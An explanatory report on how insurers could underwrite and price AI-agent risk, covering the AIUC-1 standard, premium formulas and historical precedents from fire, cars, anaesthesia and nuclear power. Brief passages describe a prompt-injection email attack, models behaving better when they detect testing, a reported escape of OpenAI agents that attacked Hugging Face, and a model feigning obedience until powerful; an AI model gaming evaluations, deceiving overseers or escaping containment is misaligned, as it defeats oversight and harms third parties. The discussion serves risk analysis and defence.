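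The most important tests for a frontier developer measure what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. AIUC-1 is designed for agents that businesses deploy and has no controls for the companies that provide the underlying models. An insurer of OpenAI or Anthropic would have to set its own requirements or rely on the developer's tests.

The insurer would also need access to confidential information and experts who could interpret it. Trout and colleagues suggest charging meaningfully less to companies that give testers deeper access. This might persuade the start-up, but it would probably do little to persuade a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to reveal secrets for a policy with a $300 million limit.

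### Security

Insurers are familiar with security requirements because cyber policies already depend on controls such as multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. AIUC-1 adds rules for agents, including the limit on which data an agent can see. CompliancePoint also lists safeguards that stop one customer's data from reaching another. The unofficial summary mentions filters on what users type and checks for tampering with the model.

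Trout and colleagues describe a stricter principle, the rule of two, that underwriters could ask about. Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes. The start-up's agent would break the rule if it could read incoming emails, look up accounts and send replies without human approval. An attacker could then send an email with hidden instructions to forward a customer's bank details. If a person had to approve each reply, the attacker would also have to get the reply past that person.

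Insurers are particularly interested in logs, the records of what an agent read, wrote and did. Some want to exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, because one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. Suppose the start-up's agent gives false advice about a mortgage. To apply the exclusion, an adjuster has to find out whether the model invented the advice or the start-up had given it bad documents. The adjuster might put the same question to the model without the start-up's software and compare the answers. Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers effectively can't enforce such an exclusion unless they have required the customer to keep the necessary logs. Insurers may therefore require logs only to protect themselves from large losses, but those logs also help engineers prevent further losses.

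A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A requirement to protect them would make sense mainly for developers, since the start-up doesn't have the weights if it rents its model from OpenAI. AIUC-1 has no such requirement because it leaves out model providers.

A warranty would be an awkward way for a frontier developer's insurer to require strict limits on who can copy the weights. Suppose the developer breaches the warranty by leaving a server unprotected for a week in May, and criminals copy the weights. The developer secures the server in June, but it can't get the weights back. If the criminals use the model to attack a hospital the following year, the attack results from something that happened during the breach of warranty, so under the British rule the insurer could refuse to pay. The hospital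 could then recover only what the developer itself could afford.

The insurer would do more good by inspecting the server in April. It has a financial reason to do so only if the developer would be liable for the thieves' crimes, which is uncertain. Trout and colleagues also expect insurers to struggle with criminal misuse of AI, as they have with cybercrime.

### People

An insurance policy for a small aircraft commonly covers flights only by named pilots, or by others who have a certain licence and a minimum number of flying hours. If a less experienced friend of the owner crashes the plane, the insurer may not pay. The rule is easy to apply because pilots record their hours and the insurer can check the record after a crash.

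AI has no measure of experience as simple as a pilot's flying hours. AIUC-1 requires companies to name people accountable for failures, which is a weaker rule than a minimum number of hours because a company could name someone who knows little about AI. The requirement may still help, because staff would know whom to call if an agent started giving dangerous advice at night.

Trout and colleagues think underwriters should find out more about the people who manage AI risk, and call this information some of the most valuable an underwriter can gather. They suggest asking who manages AI risk, what powers that person has, and whether he or she can explain the main safeguards. An underwriter might learn a great deal by asking the start-up's head of safety whether he has ever delayed a release. These questions would help underwriters choose customers, but a good answer wouldn't oblige the start-up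 to keep the same person in the job for the rest of the year.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* makes a related proposal to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. It recommends that, before a financial firm deploys an AI system, skilled and independent people review it and someone is clearly accountable for the decision. This is advice to regulators about good practice, and it doesn't commit AIUC or any insurer to refuse a claim when a firm ignores it.

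An insurer could turn these ideas into terms closer to the aviation rule. It could require background checks for employees who can access a model's weights, and approval from two people before anyone copies the weights. It could also require training for employees who supervise an agent, or cover a release only if a named safety officer had signed off on it. The two-person rule would be the easiest to enforce, because the computer could block copying until a second person approved. Training would be harder to judge, since an employee can finish a course without learning much.

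Personnel terms might also cause trouble for small companies. If its only qualified safety officer resigned, the start-up could lose its cover until it hired a replacement. A fair policy would allow some time to hire one, during which the insurer might require the start-up to stop giving its agent new powers.

### How one insurer's term becomes a general rule

A condition in one policy affects one company, but it can spread through reinsurers because each deals with many insurers. If a reinsurer agreed to share AI losses only on policies that required quarterly tests, every insurer that wanted its support would have to require those tests. Trout and colleagues recommend that reinsurers make such demands.

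Customers can spread a requirement too. A bank that can't judge the start-up's agent itself may require AIUC-1 certification in its purchase contract, and the start-up would then have to comply even if it had no insurance. *What to Make of AIUC-1* notes that business buyers are beginning to ask sellers how they secure their agents, but that the certificate's influence will depend partly on whether the market accepts it.

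Courts may also come to expect what insurers require. In negligence cases, American courts can use the Hand formula, under which a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the reduction in the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose a test costs $40,000 and would reduce the chance of a $5 million loss by two percentage points. The test would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, so a company that skipped it would probably be negligent. If insurers require the test from most of the company's competitors, the company will also find it hard to argue that the test was impractical.

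According to Trout and colleagues, a certificate will almost never decide such a case by itself. They note that American courts rarely refer to ISO 27001, a private information security standard, when deciding what counts as reasonable security. Courts prefer a NIST framework, apparently because it is free and comes from the government. Trout and colleagues expect the same with AI, so AIUC-1 may influence courts mostly through the test records it produces.

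Legislators can go further and give a standard legal force, as they did with some of the electrical standards of Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body that insurers founded. In 2026 Connecticut created a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification will help a company in court but won't fully protect it, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

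This could go wrong if the standard is weak. Suppose a law presumes that a certified company took reasonable care. If certification is too easy, fewer victims will win their cases, and insurers will pay less even though agents cause as much harm as before. Insurers would then have no financial reason to make the standard stricter. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that lawmakers might adopt a bad standard too early, and that insurers' incentives to set good ones depend on how well liability law works.

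### Would insurers compete by dropping conditions?

A start-up may prefer an insurer that doesn't demand tests. If insurers compete for such customers, they might drop their safety requirements. Trout reports that critics of regulation by insurance cite cases where insurers underpriced risks to win business, failed to coordinate, or encouraged superficial compliance.

Competition doesn't always have this effect. Suppose the start-up's expected claims are $200,000 a year without tests and $120,000 with them, and the tests cost $50,000 a year. If we ignore insurers' expenses and profits, an insurer that requires the tests can charge $120,000, which brings the start-up's total spending to $170,000. An insurer that doesn't require them must charge $200,000 to break even, so the start-up saves $30,000 by choosing the stricter insurer.

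This result depends on accurate prices. If the second insurer wants to grow quickly and charges only $150,000, the start-up will choose it and skip the tests. The insurer will lose $50,000 a year on average. If those losses come from many small claims, it will soon notice its mistake and either raise its price or start requiring tests.

But suppose the tests prevent only one kind of accident, which costs $8 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The average cost is still $80,000 a year, but in most years the careless insurer collects $150,000 and pays only $120,000 in claims. It has about a 90% chance of going ten years without the accident. During that time it looks more efficient than its strict competitor, which may drop the tests to keep its customers. Competition is therefore most likely to remove the conditions that guard against rare disasters, which developers also have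 the least incentive to prevent.

Trout and colleagues expect a common standard to give underwriters a minimum that they would be reluctant to go below, even when insurers compete hard for business. But insurers can ignore a voluntary standard. Reinsurers could do more to enforce one by refusing to share the losses of insurers whose policies lack proper conditions, although they also compete for business.

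*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that certifiers tend to be lenient when developers choose and pay them, and it proposes mandatory insurance instead. An insurer has more to lose than a certifier because it pays when an accident happens. But developers would choose and pay their insurers too, so a law requiring insurance might also have to set minimum safety conditions.

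## How insurers can price AI harm without a history of claims

An insurer that wants to reward careful companies with lower premiums has to estimate what each customer's accidents will cost. Car insurers can use a long record of past crashes. The record for AI agents is short, and the technology changes so quickly that even recent claims may involve systems nobody uses any more.

### The parts of a premium

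A premium has to cover what the insurer expects to pay in claims, what it costs to run the business, and the risk that its estimates are wrong:

premium = expected loss + expenses + charge for uncertainty and capital

The expected loss is the number of claims the insurer expects in a year (the frequency) multiplied by the average cost of a claim (the severity). If one customer in fifty makes a claim each year and the average claim costs $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000 per customer. Expenses include underwriters' salaries, brokers' commissions and any tests the insurer pays for.

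The insurer must also hold capital for bad years, and the investors who supply it want a return. If a policy requires an extra $1 million of capital and investors want 8% a year, the insurer has to add $80,000 to the premium, even if it expects to pay only $10,000 in claims. It needs more capital if one fault could cause losses for many customers at once.

Insurers charge extra when they don't trust their own estimate of a risk. A car insurer's bad luck with one driver tends to be offset by good luck with another, but an insurer that underestimates how often chatbots give harmful advice undercharges every customer with a chatbot and loses more with each policy it sells.

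These charges can make up most of the price. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks a few of them might sell a frontier developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual price of 6–10% of the limit. At 8%, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. If the developer had a 0.2% chance each year of an accident that used up the whole limit, the insurer would expect to pay an average of only $600,000 a year for such accidents. Much of the rest would cover the cost of capital and the risk that the true chance is far higher than 0.2%.

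### Why past claims are a poor guide

Insurers usually estimate the frequency and severity of losses from past claims, assuming that next year will resemble the last few. Trout and colleagues doubt that this works for AI agents, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. An agent that only answers questions at the start of the policy may be moving money by the end.

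AI incidents also seem to be becoming less frequent relative to usage, but more severe. AIUC compared an index of publicly known AI incidents with an index of AI usage from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the period. But the worst incidents became more expensive. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline one discount, while Google now faces a lawsuit over false statements in its AI search results that allegedly cost Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, tens of millions of dollars in contracts. An insurer that relied on claims from 2023 might charge too much to cover small mistakes and too little to cover large ones.

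The evidence for the fall in frequency is weak. Trout and colleagues admit that the data are noisy, cover a short period and combine very different kinds of harm.

Insurers also never hear about many incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that the law doesn't require companies to report many AI failures, and that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI. They are more hopeful about self-driving cars, because crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough for insurers to build a reliable model.

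### Tests in place of claims

An executive at Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges reinsurance, described the choice at a panel covered by The Royal Gazette. Insurers could study lawsuits to estimate frequency and severity, he said, or they could "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Trout and colleagues want insurers to do both, and to put the results into this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system design × sector × accumulation risk) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

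To estimate how severe a loss could be, insurers can often start with what similar harm costs when a person causes it. A chatbot that reproduces a copyrighted text, for example, creates much the same legal risk as an employee who copies one. Red teaming then helps the insurer estimate the worst case. If skilled attackers try for weeks and can't make an agent reveal customer data, the insurer has some reason to expect a smaller maximum loss.

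Probability is harder to estimate, so Trout and colleagues propose using evaluation scores instead of claims data. Testers run an AI agent through a realistic sample of its normal work and count how often it fails in each way. The result is like the table of accident rates an actuary would normally compile from past claims, but it describes one particular agent with its current model, instructions and safeguards. General benchmarks, which put the same questions to every model, are less useful because a bank's agent, for example, may never face those questions.

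Exposure means how much the customer uses the agent. Insurers usually judge this from revenue or the number of employees, but a small firm whose agents answer customers all day may have more exposure than a large one that uses AI only to summarise documents. At present insurers can't see which models their customers run or for what purposes, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. AIUC's partners report that usage tends to jump when a company moves from a trial to normal operation, so a figure on an application form can soon become far too low. Trout and colleagues would like model providers to give insurers usage records, such as the number of requests a customer sends, much as a device in a lorry can record how it is driven.

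The insurer then adjusts the price for the design of the system, including features whose effect it can't measure exactly. Property insurers similarly adjust for the slope of the land and the brush around a house. Trout and colleagues give the example of defences against prompt injection. One technique, called CaMeL, keeps the commands an agent follows separate from the data it reads, which provides some security guarantees. Other defences only look for suspicious text, and a creative attacker can get past them. An insurer should charge less for systems with the stronger defence. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

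Sector matters because an agent that gives financial advice can cause larger losses and more trouble with regulators than one that tracks a shop's stock. Trout and colleagues consider the last adjustment, for accumulation risk, the most uncertain.

### The price of one agent

The start-up that sells banks a customer-service agent wants $10 million of cover. An underwriter might price it as shown below. All the figures are invented, and the example ignores the retention.

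| Step | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | 2 million conversations a year | |
| Seriously wrong answers in tests | 20 in 10,000 | 4,000 wrong answers a year |
| Wrong answers that lead to a claim | 1 in 200 | 20 claims a year |
| Average cost of a claim | $4,000 | $80,000 |
| Large data leak | 0.4% annual chance of a $5 million loss | $20,000 more, making $100,000 |
| Design: a person approves large refunds | × 0.8 | $80,000 |
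| Sector: banking | × 1.5 | $120,000 |
| Accumulation risk | × 1.1 | $132,000 |
| Expenses and capital | + $44,000 | $176,000 |
| Profit margin of 12% | ÷ 0.88 | $200,000 |

Trout and colleagues' formula has no separate term for expenses or capital, so the table adds one. Without that term, the premium would be $150,000.

Only one number in the table, the 20 wrong answers in 10,000, came from the tests. The underwriter had to estimate what share of wrong answers lead to claims, since many bank customers won't notice the mistake or won't lose anything by it. If the true share is one in 100, the premium should be $320,000. It should also be $320,000 if the chance of a large leak is 2% instead of 0.4%. Red teaming can't establish the chance of a leak, because it shows what an attacker could do but not how many attackers will try.

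The discount for human approval may be a mistake too. If a person was approving refunds during the tests, the results already include the benefit, so the underwriter has counted it twice. A discount makes more sense for a feature that the tests didn't cover, such as a switch that lets staff shut the agent down before a mistake spreads.

### What tests can't price

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. But at a rate just below 0.1%, the agent would still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

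The trials also have to be independent and resemble the agent's real work. If testers reword one question about mortgages 3,000 times, they learn very little about how the agent handles overdrafts.

Rare, expensive failures are the hardest to price in this way. If the start-up's agent made an $8 million mistake once in ten million conversations, then at two million conversations a year, the mistake would happen about once every five years. The average cost would be $1.6 million a year, eight times the premium in the table. Yet a test of 10,000 conversations would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the mistake.

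A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. If it is more careful with testers than with customers, extra trials will only make the insurer more confident in the wrong failure rate. Trout expects AI risk to involve less deliberate evasion than cyber risk, where criminals keep changing their methods, but he makes an exception for AI systems that scheme against their creators. An insurer could compare test results with logs of real conversations, which would help it estimate the rate of common failures but not of one that hasn't happened yet.

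### Models that insurers can't inspect

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of vetted partners. Gallagher Re warned that insurers will struggle to price AI risk if developers keep their most capable models from independent testers, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Ed Pocock, the broker's head of cyber security, told Global Reinsurance that such a model "cannot be meaningfully priced". He expects insurers to charge extra for the uncertainty instead, and to treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. A small developer might then pay more for insurance than a large one that takes less care.

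Independent testers can still evaluate a model whose release is restricted. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos and published its findings. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, performed about as well on the same hacking tasks. An insurer could learn something about Mythos's abilities from that comparison, but not about how well Anthropic controls access to the model.

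The restriction matters little to the start-up's insurer, which can test the finished agent, but it matters much more to Anthropic's own insurers and to cyber insurers whose customers might be attacked with a stolen copy.

Gallagher Re also criticised the benchmarks that developers publish. Leading models score about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test, so the scores barely separate one model from another. Developers also increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. These are good reasons not to base a premium on a published score, but they apply less to private tests of a customer's own agent. Testing can also be affordable. One broad set of tests, run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, cost just under $5,000, a small amount compared with a $200,000 premium.

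### How insurers priced other risks with little data

Insurers have sold cover for new and poorly understood dangers before. Trout examined four of them, mainly through loss ratios, which are claims as a percentage of premiums. He treated 40–60% as a typical target. A ratio above 90% suggests insurers charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and a ratio below 40% suggests they charged too much.

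American insurers had to set premiums for nuclear power with almost no accidents to learn from. In 1981 researchers worked backwards from those premiums and calculated that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government report had put the figure at once in 20,000 reactor-years, fifty times less often. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

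This could show that the insurers understood reactors well, or that they understood them poorly and charged extra for the uncertainty, which would raise the accident rate their premiums seem to imply. There is better evidence that they could tell safer plants from riskier ones. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurers that share this risk, inspects each site and adds surcharges for poor results, and its ratings correlate with the regulator's reports. But policy limits protected these insurers from the largest losses. Adjusted for inflation, the most they will cover has barely grown since 1957.

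Before September 2001, insurers didn't try to price terrorism risk. They typically covered it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost, even though earlier attacks had caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion, and many insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The danger to the airport had surely not grown that much, so at least one of the two prices was badly wrong. Specialist firms have since built models of terrorism risk, which underwriters consider very uncertain but better than nothing.

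Life insurers had long used records of past epidemics to plan for extra deaths, and they came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well. Property insurers hadn't expected long lockdowns and lost heavily on policies that pay businesses for lost income, partly because courts rejected some insurers' arguments that their policies excluded pandemics. Cyber insurers didn't foresee that criminals would take advantage of millions of people suddenly working from home.

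Cyber insurance is probably the closest comparison with AI. Early models of large cyber losses relied almost entirely on "expert judgement, conjecture and speculation", according to Gallagher Re's *Evaluation of Cyber Models* (2022). Gallagher Re warns that vendors still update their models every year and that the updates materially change the results. Yet the market survived its first big test in 2017, when NotPetya cost insurers about $3 billion and WannaCry about $60 million. The industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. Trout concludes that insurers had priced large attacks fairly well, but by his own standard a ratio below 40% suggests that they were overcharging. Exclusions and low limits for catastrophes also kept their losses down.

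Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic. Schwarcz and Wolff describe a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 that surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. If the surge began in 2019, the pandemic can't explain all of it.

Trout infers from these cases that insurers price a risk competently when they know it exists, even if they are very unsure of its size, and fail when they haven't thought of it. This distinction isn't always clear, because insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 and had paid claims for attacks, but hadn't imagined one as large as September 11. They have also heard many warnings about AI catastrophes, but may still be unable to estimate the size of one.

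### Whether a rough price can guide behaviour

Schwarcz and Wolff object that an insurer that can't judge a customer's precautions bases the premium on the customer's revenue and sector instead. They say most cyber premiums are set this way, so a company that spends more on security often pays the same premium as before. They expect AI insurance to have this problem too, partly because insurers that demand intrusive inspections may lose customers.

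Trout accepts much of this but argues that a crude price can still discourage companies from doing too much of a risky activity. The start-up's $200,000 premium works out at ten cents per conversation. If the agent earns only six cents per conversation after other costs, the start-up has a reason to use it less, but if the agent earns fifty cents, the start-up will carry on. The price doesn't give the start-up a reason to add a safeguard in either case, so the insurer would have to make the safeguard a condition of cover.

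Even this modest effect requires a premium that rises with usage. If the insurer bases the premium on revenue, a company that doubles its agents' work without earning more pays nothing extra.

The underwriter would soon correct a wrong guess about claims for bad advice, because they are frequent, but a wrong guess about the data leak could take much longer to correct. The chance of ten years without a leak is 82% if the annual risk is 2%, and 96% if it is 0.4%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Meanwhile, a price that was too low would encourage the start-up to expand.

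A frontier developer's insurer would have no history of claims for nearly all the harm it worried about. A rough premium would probably be better than charging nothing, as insurers did for terrorism before 2001, because the developer would have to pay something now for disasters it might otherwise ignore.

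## What insurers achieved with fire, cars, anaesthesia and nuclear power

People who want insurers to help govern AI often point to older industries in which insurers paid for accidents and helped prevent them. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers already do some of the work of safety regulators in many areas, and sometimes do it better.

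Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that a government agency inspects only a small sample of what companies do, and that its staff don't pay for the accidents they fail to prevent. A court learns only what the two parties tell it. An insurer collects data on its customers and their claims, and it loses money if it misjudges them. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, they add that competition rewards insurers for finding cheap precautions, because an insurer that requires them can charge less than its rivals.

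Insurers may also pay for precautions that help people other than the buyer. One example is Lojack, a transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. Thieves steal fewer cars in general when many cars have one, but no owner will spend money to protect a neighbour's car. An insurer that covers both cars gains when either is protected, and insurers often took 20% off the premium for drivers who installed the device.

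Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers aren't always better regulators than the government. Insurers are often credited with helping to reduce electrical fires, car crashes, deaths under anaesthesia and nuclear accidents. Safety improved in all four areas, but governments, engineers and victims' lawyers were working on the same problems, so it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed.

### Electrical fires

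In the 1890s electric wiring was new and dangerous, and fire insurers paid when it burned a building down. They backed a testing laboratory that opened in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau and later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The laboratory tests products such as switches and lamps against written standards, and a product that passes can carry its mark. An insurer or a city inspector can then check for the mark instead of testing each product.

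The insurance industry also wrote many of the early fire prevention and building standards. According to the Cato Institute article, builders, firefighters, courts and lawmakers later accepted these standards as the state of the art. UL's influence therefore reached buildings that the original insurers didn't cover.

Estimating how many fires UL prevented is much harder. The number of fires is a poor guide because the use of electricity grew so much. If the number of wired buildings grew from 1,000 to a million while the share that burned each year fell from 1% to 0.1%, annual fires would rise from 10 to 1,000, even though each building was ten times safer. A fair estimate would have to use the rate of fires per building and separate the effect of UL's work from that of better insulation, circuit breakers, city inspections and faster fire brigades. Insurers helped write some of the rules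 that cities enforced, so even a perfect record of fires would not be enough to separate their contributions exactly.

Trout and colleagues cite UL as evidence that insurers can cooperate on a new technology. UL's founding shows that they can, but it gives little evidence of how much harm their cooperation prevented.

Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, which seems to give the laboratory a reason to be lenient. Weil argues in an essay for AI Frontiers that manufacturers still want strict tests, because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it would burn, and they want a mark they can trust. He doubts that buyers would create the same pressure for AI, because a rogue model might attack a company that never bought anything from its developer. The contrast is real but somewhat overstated, since a fire that starts in one flat can also burn the neighbours' homes.

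### Crash tests

American car insurers entirely fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit organisation that crashes new cars and publishes the results. Its ratings cover, for example, how well a car's roof protects people in a rollover. Buyers can use the ratings to choose a safer car, and manufacturers improve their designs to get a better rating. A redesign protects everyone who drives that model, whether or not their insurer helped fund the test. Insurers also lobbied the government to make airbags mandatory.

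The federal government began testing new cars for consumers in the late 1970s, and IIHS began its frontal crash ratings in 1995. The Cato Institute article's claim that IIHS rated cars long before the government did is therefore doubtful for frontal crash tests.

Deaths per mile driven on American roads have fallen by about three-quarters since the mid-1960s, but most of the fall came before 1995. Federal law required seat belts in new cars from the late 1960s. States later made people wear them and punished drunk driving more severely, while roads and emergency medicine improved. The crash ratings can therefore explain only part of the later, smaller fall. The airbag campaign may also deserve some credit, although manufacturers had to develop the technology and regulators had to require it.

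Comparing drivers of highly rated cars with other drivers wouldn't settle the matter either, because careful people may be more likely to buy a safe car. A study of monitoring devices, which record how a customer drives, gives better evidence on a related question, whether insurers can change how people drive. Trout reports that safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, but that those who accepted it also became about 30% safer afterwards.

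Car insurance can also make drivers less careful. Trout cites research by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of this moral hazard when more drivers bought insurance. The resulting deaths reduce the net regulatory effect of car insurance, and a study of crash tests alone would not count them.

In most American states, a person injured in a car accident can claim from the at-fault driver's insurer. In "no-fault" states, people mostly claim from their own insurers. An insurer in a no-fault state has less reason to care whether its customers injure other people, so Ben-Shahar and Logue thought that no-fault rules might weaken insurers' role as regulators. Yet according to Trout, the many studies comparing the two systems have found no conclusive evidence that no-fault rules increase accidents. The difference may be hard to detect because drivers who avoid hitting others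 also avoid hurting themselves.

### Deaths under anaesthesia

In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project, which asked anaesthetists to read closed malpractice claim files from many insurers and look for patterns. An insurer closes a file once the claim has been settled or dropped, and by then it may contain the patient's records, staff statements and expert opinions.

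A single hospital might see a death under anaesthesia once in several years and blame bad luck, but in a large collection of files the same mistake appears many times. Often, a patient stopped getting enough oxygen and nobody noticed in time. Reviewers concluded that better monitoring, for example with a pulse oximeter (a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood), would have prevented many of these injuries.

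Trout and colleagues say the project turned pooled claims into best practices that helped reduce deaths sharply, and that insurance became easier to get. By one widely repeated estimate, US deaths caused by anaesthesia fell from about one in 5,000 operations in the early 1980s to about one in 200,000 by the late 1990s. Researchers who counted such deaths more broadly have found much higher rates, so the true fall may be smaller. Researchers can't calculate it from the claims, because insurers have no files on operations that went well.

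The timing also makes it hard to credit the project with the whole improvement. Pulse oximeters were spreading through hospitals anyway, drugs and training were improving, and the society adopted national monitoring standards in 1986, before the project published its main findings on monitoring. The findings could still have persuaded doctors to follow the standards.

Insurers contributed mainly by letting doctors study their files. The doctors found the patterns, wrote the standards and changed how they worked. The project is therefore a weak example of insurers forcing customers to be careful, but it shows how useful insurers' records can be to people who understand the hazard.

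### Nuclear power

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The inspectors, some of them engineers on loan from other operators, review areas such as training, maintenance and how staff respond to small faults. INPO then grades the plant.

The operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which they set up in 1980. It covers damage to their plants and some of the cost of long outages. NEIL considers INPO's grades when it sets its terms, so an operator that has to explain a bad grade to its colleagues may also pay more for insurance.

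If ten operators of equal size own a mutual insurer and one has an accident that costs the insurer $1 billion, each operator bears roughly $100 million of the loss. The other nine therefore have a good reason to ask about the tenth's safety measures before an accident, and they employ engineers who can understand the answers. Trout says scholars generally find mutuals better at preventing losses than insurers owned by outside investors, partly because of this peer pressure.

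No American power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island, and emergency shutdowns have become much rarer. NEIL doesn't deserve all the credit. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules after the accident. Operators also lose a lot of money whenever a reactor is idle, so they have a reason to run it well even without insurance. INPO existed before NEIL and might have achieved much the same without any link to premiums.

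NEIL's cover also differs from what most AI governance researchers have in mind, because it pays for the operators' own losses. American Nuclear Insurers covers the operators' liability to the public. It belongs to outside investors, but it has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff and no competitor for some of the cover that the law requires. Trout thinks its monopoly helps explain why it works so hard to prevent accidents. The nuclear case therefore supports specialised insurers with few rivals at least as well as it supports mutuals.

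### Why many insurers do less

In a 2022 reply to Ben-Shahar and Logue, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept that insurers fight moral hazard, but they call this work damage control rather than regulation. They deny that it usually makes the world safer than it would be without insurance. For example, a factory might have 10 accidents a year when it is uninsured, and 14 once it buys insurance and its managers relax. If the insurer's inspectors then bring the number down to 11, they have prevented three accidents a year, but the factory still has one more than it did without insurance.

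They also explain why an insurer may not try to get below 10. Suppose it spends $500,000 on a new way to prevent fires, which reduces a customer's expected claims by $300,000 a year. The insurer would recover its money in less than two years if the customer stayed. But after the first year a rival can offer the customer a lower premium, because the factory is now safer and the rival didn't pay for the research. If the customer switches, the first insurer loses $200,000. The customer might also decide that it no longer needs insurance. Trout notes that a law requiring cover would stop the customer from dropping insurance, but not from switching to a rival.

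UL and IIHS avoid this problem because many insurers share the cost of the research. A safer car also benefits an insurer's rivals, but those rivals have helped to pay for the crash test. This suggests that Abraham and Schwarcz's objection applies most strongly to research by a single insurer in a competitive market. According to Trout, they agree that specialised insurers can prevent losses effectively, so the two sides disagree less about nuclear power than about insurance in general.

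The sides also agree that some insurers lack the necessary information. Ben-Shahar and Logue say that health insurers don't know which products their customers use or how carefully they use them. A liability insurer can ask a manufacturer about its designs, parts and quality checks, which costs far less than questioning a million customers.

A more cynical objection is that insurers as a group need accidents, since nobody buys insurance against a danger that has disappeared. *The Dark Side of Insurance*, by Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat, warns that insurers might lobby against technology that reduces risk. The insurers' campaign for airbags is an obvious counterexample, although airbags reduce injuries without making car insurance unnecessary. Trout says that other scholars, including Abraham and Schwarcz, dispute this theory.

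Insurance for company directors and officers is a clearer case of failure. It pays out when shareholders sue a company's leaders, for example for lying about profits. The insurer would save money by preventing such misconduct, and its customers are large corporations that can afford advice. But when Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in this market in the mid-2000s, they found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered. Trout summarises the finding by saying that insurers often failed to take steps that would meaningfully limit misconduct.

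Baker and Griffith's explanation is that a company's managers choose the insurer, and they don't want one that watches how they run the business. If an insurer insisted on watching them, they could go to a competitor. The insurer can still charge more for a company that looks risky, but shareholders pay the premium, so a higher premium gives the managers little personal reason to behave better.

In a 2015 study that Trout cites, Shauhin Talesh found a similar problem in insurance against claims by employees. These insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than on making the workplace healthier for staff. Better paperwork can sometimes reduce an employer's legal risk even if the workplace doesn't improve, but it can't protect a patient under anaesthesia from a lack of oxygen.

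### Which of these conditions AI meets

Insurers and their partners did best with accidents that happened often and for similar reasons. Businesses that use AI agents increasingly face accidents of this kind, because a customer-service agent can make the same mistake thousands of times. If insurers pooled their records, they could learn from those mistakes as anaesthetists learned from closed claims. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared database of AI incidents and a law requiring companies to disclose severe ones.

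The worst accidents that a frontier developer might cause have no such record. Studying small faults could be a partial substitute, as in nuclear power, where INPO could do so without waiting for a meltdown. AI developers have small faults too. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weil argues in AI Frontiers that the failures behind this attack, including weakened safeguards and poor containment, could also lead to a far worse disaster. His argument is plausible for an escape or a theft, but less convincing for a danger without small warnings, such as a model that behaves well until it has enough power to stop obeying.

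The successful inspectors also knew what to look for, and the things they tested, such as a switch at UL or a car's roof, stayed much the same afterwards. An AI agent's behaviour can change overnight or when it is given new instructions, and engineers don't fully understand why models behave as they do. Underwriters can still inspect fairly well the safeguards that most resemble a fire door or a valve, such as limits on who can copy a model's weights and rules requiring a person to approve large payments.

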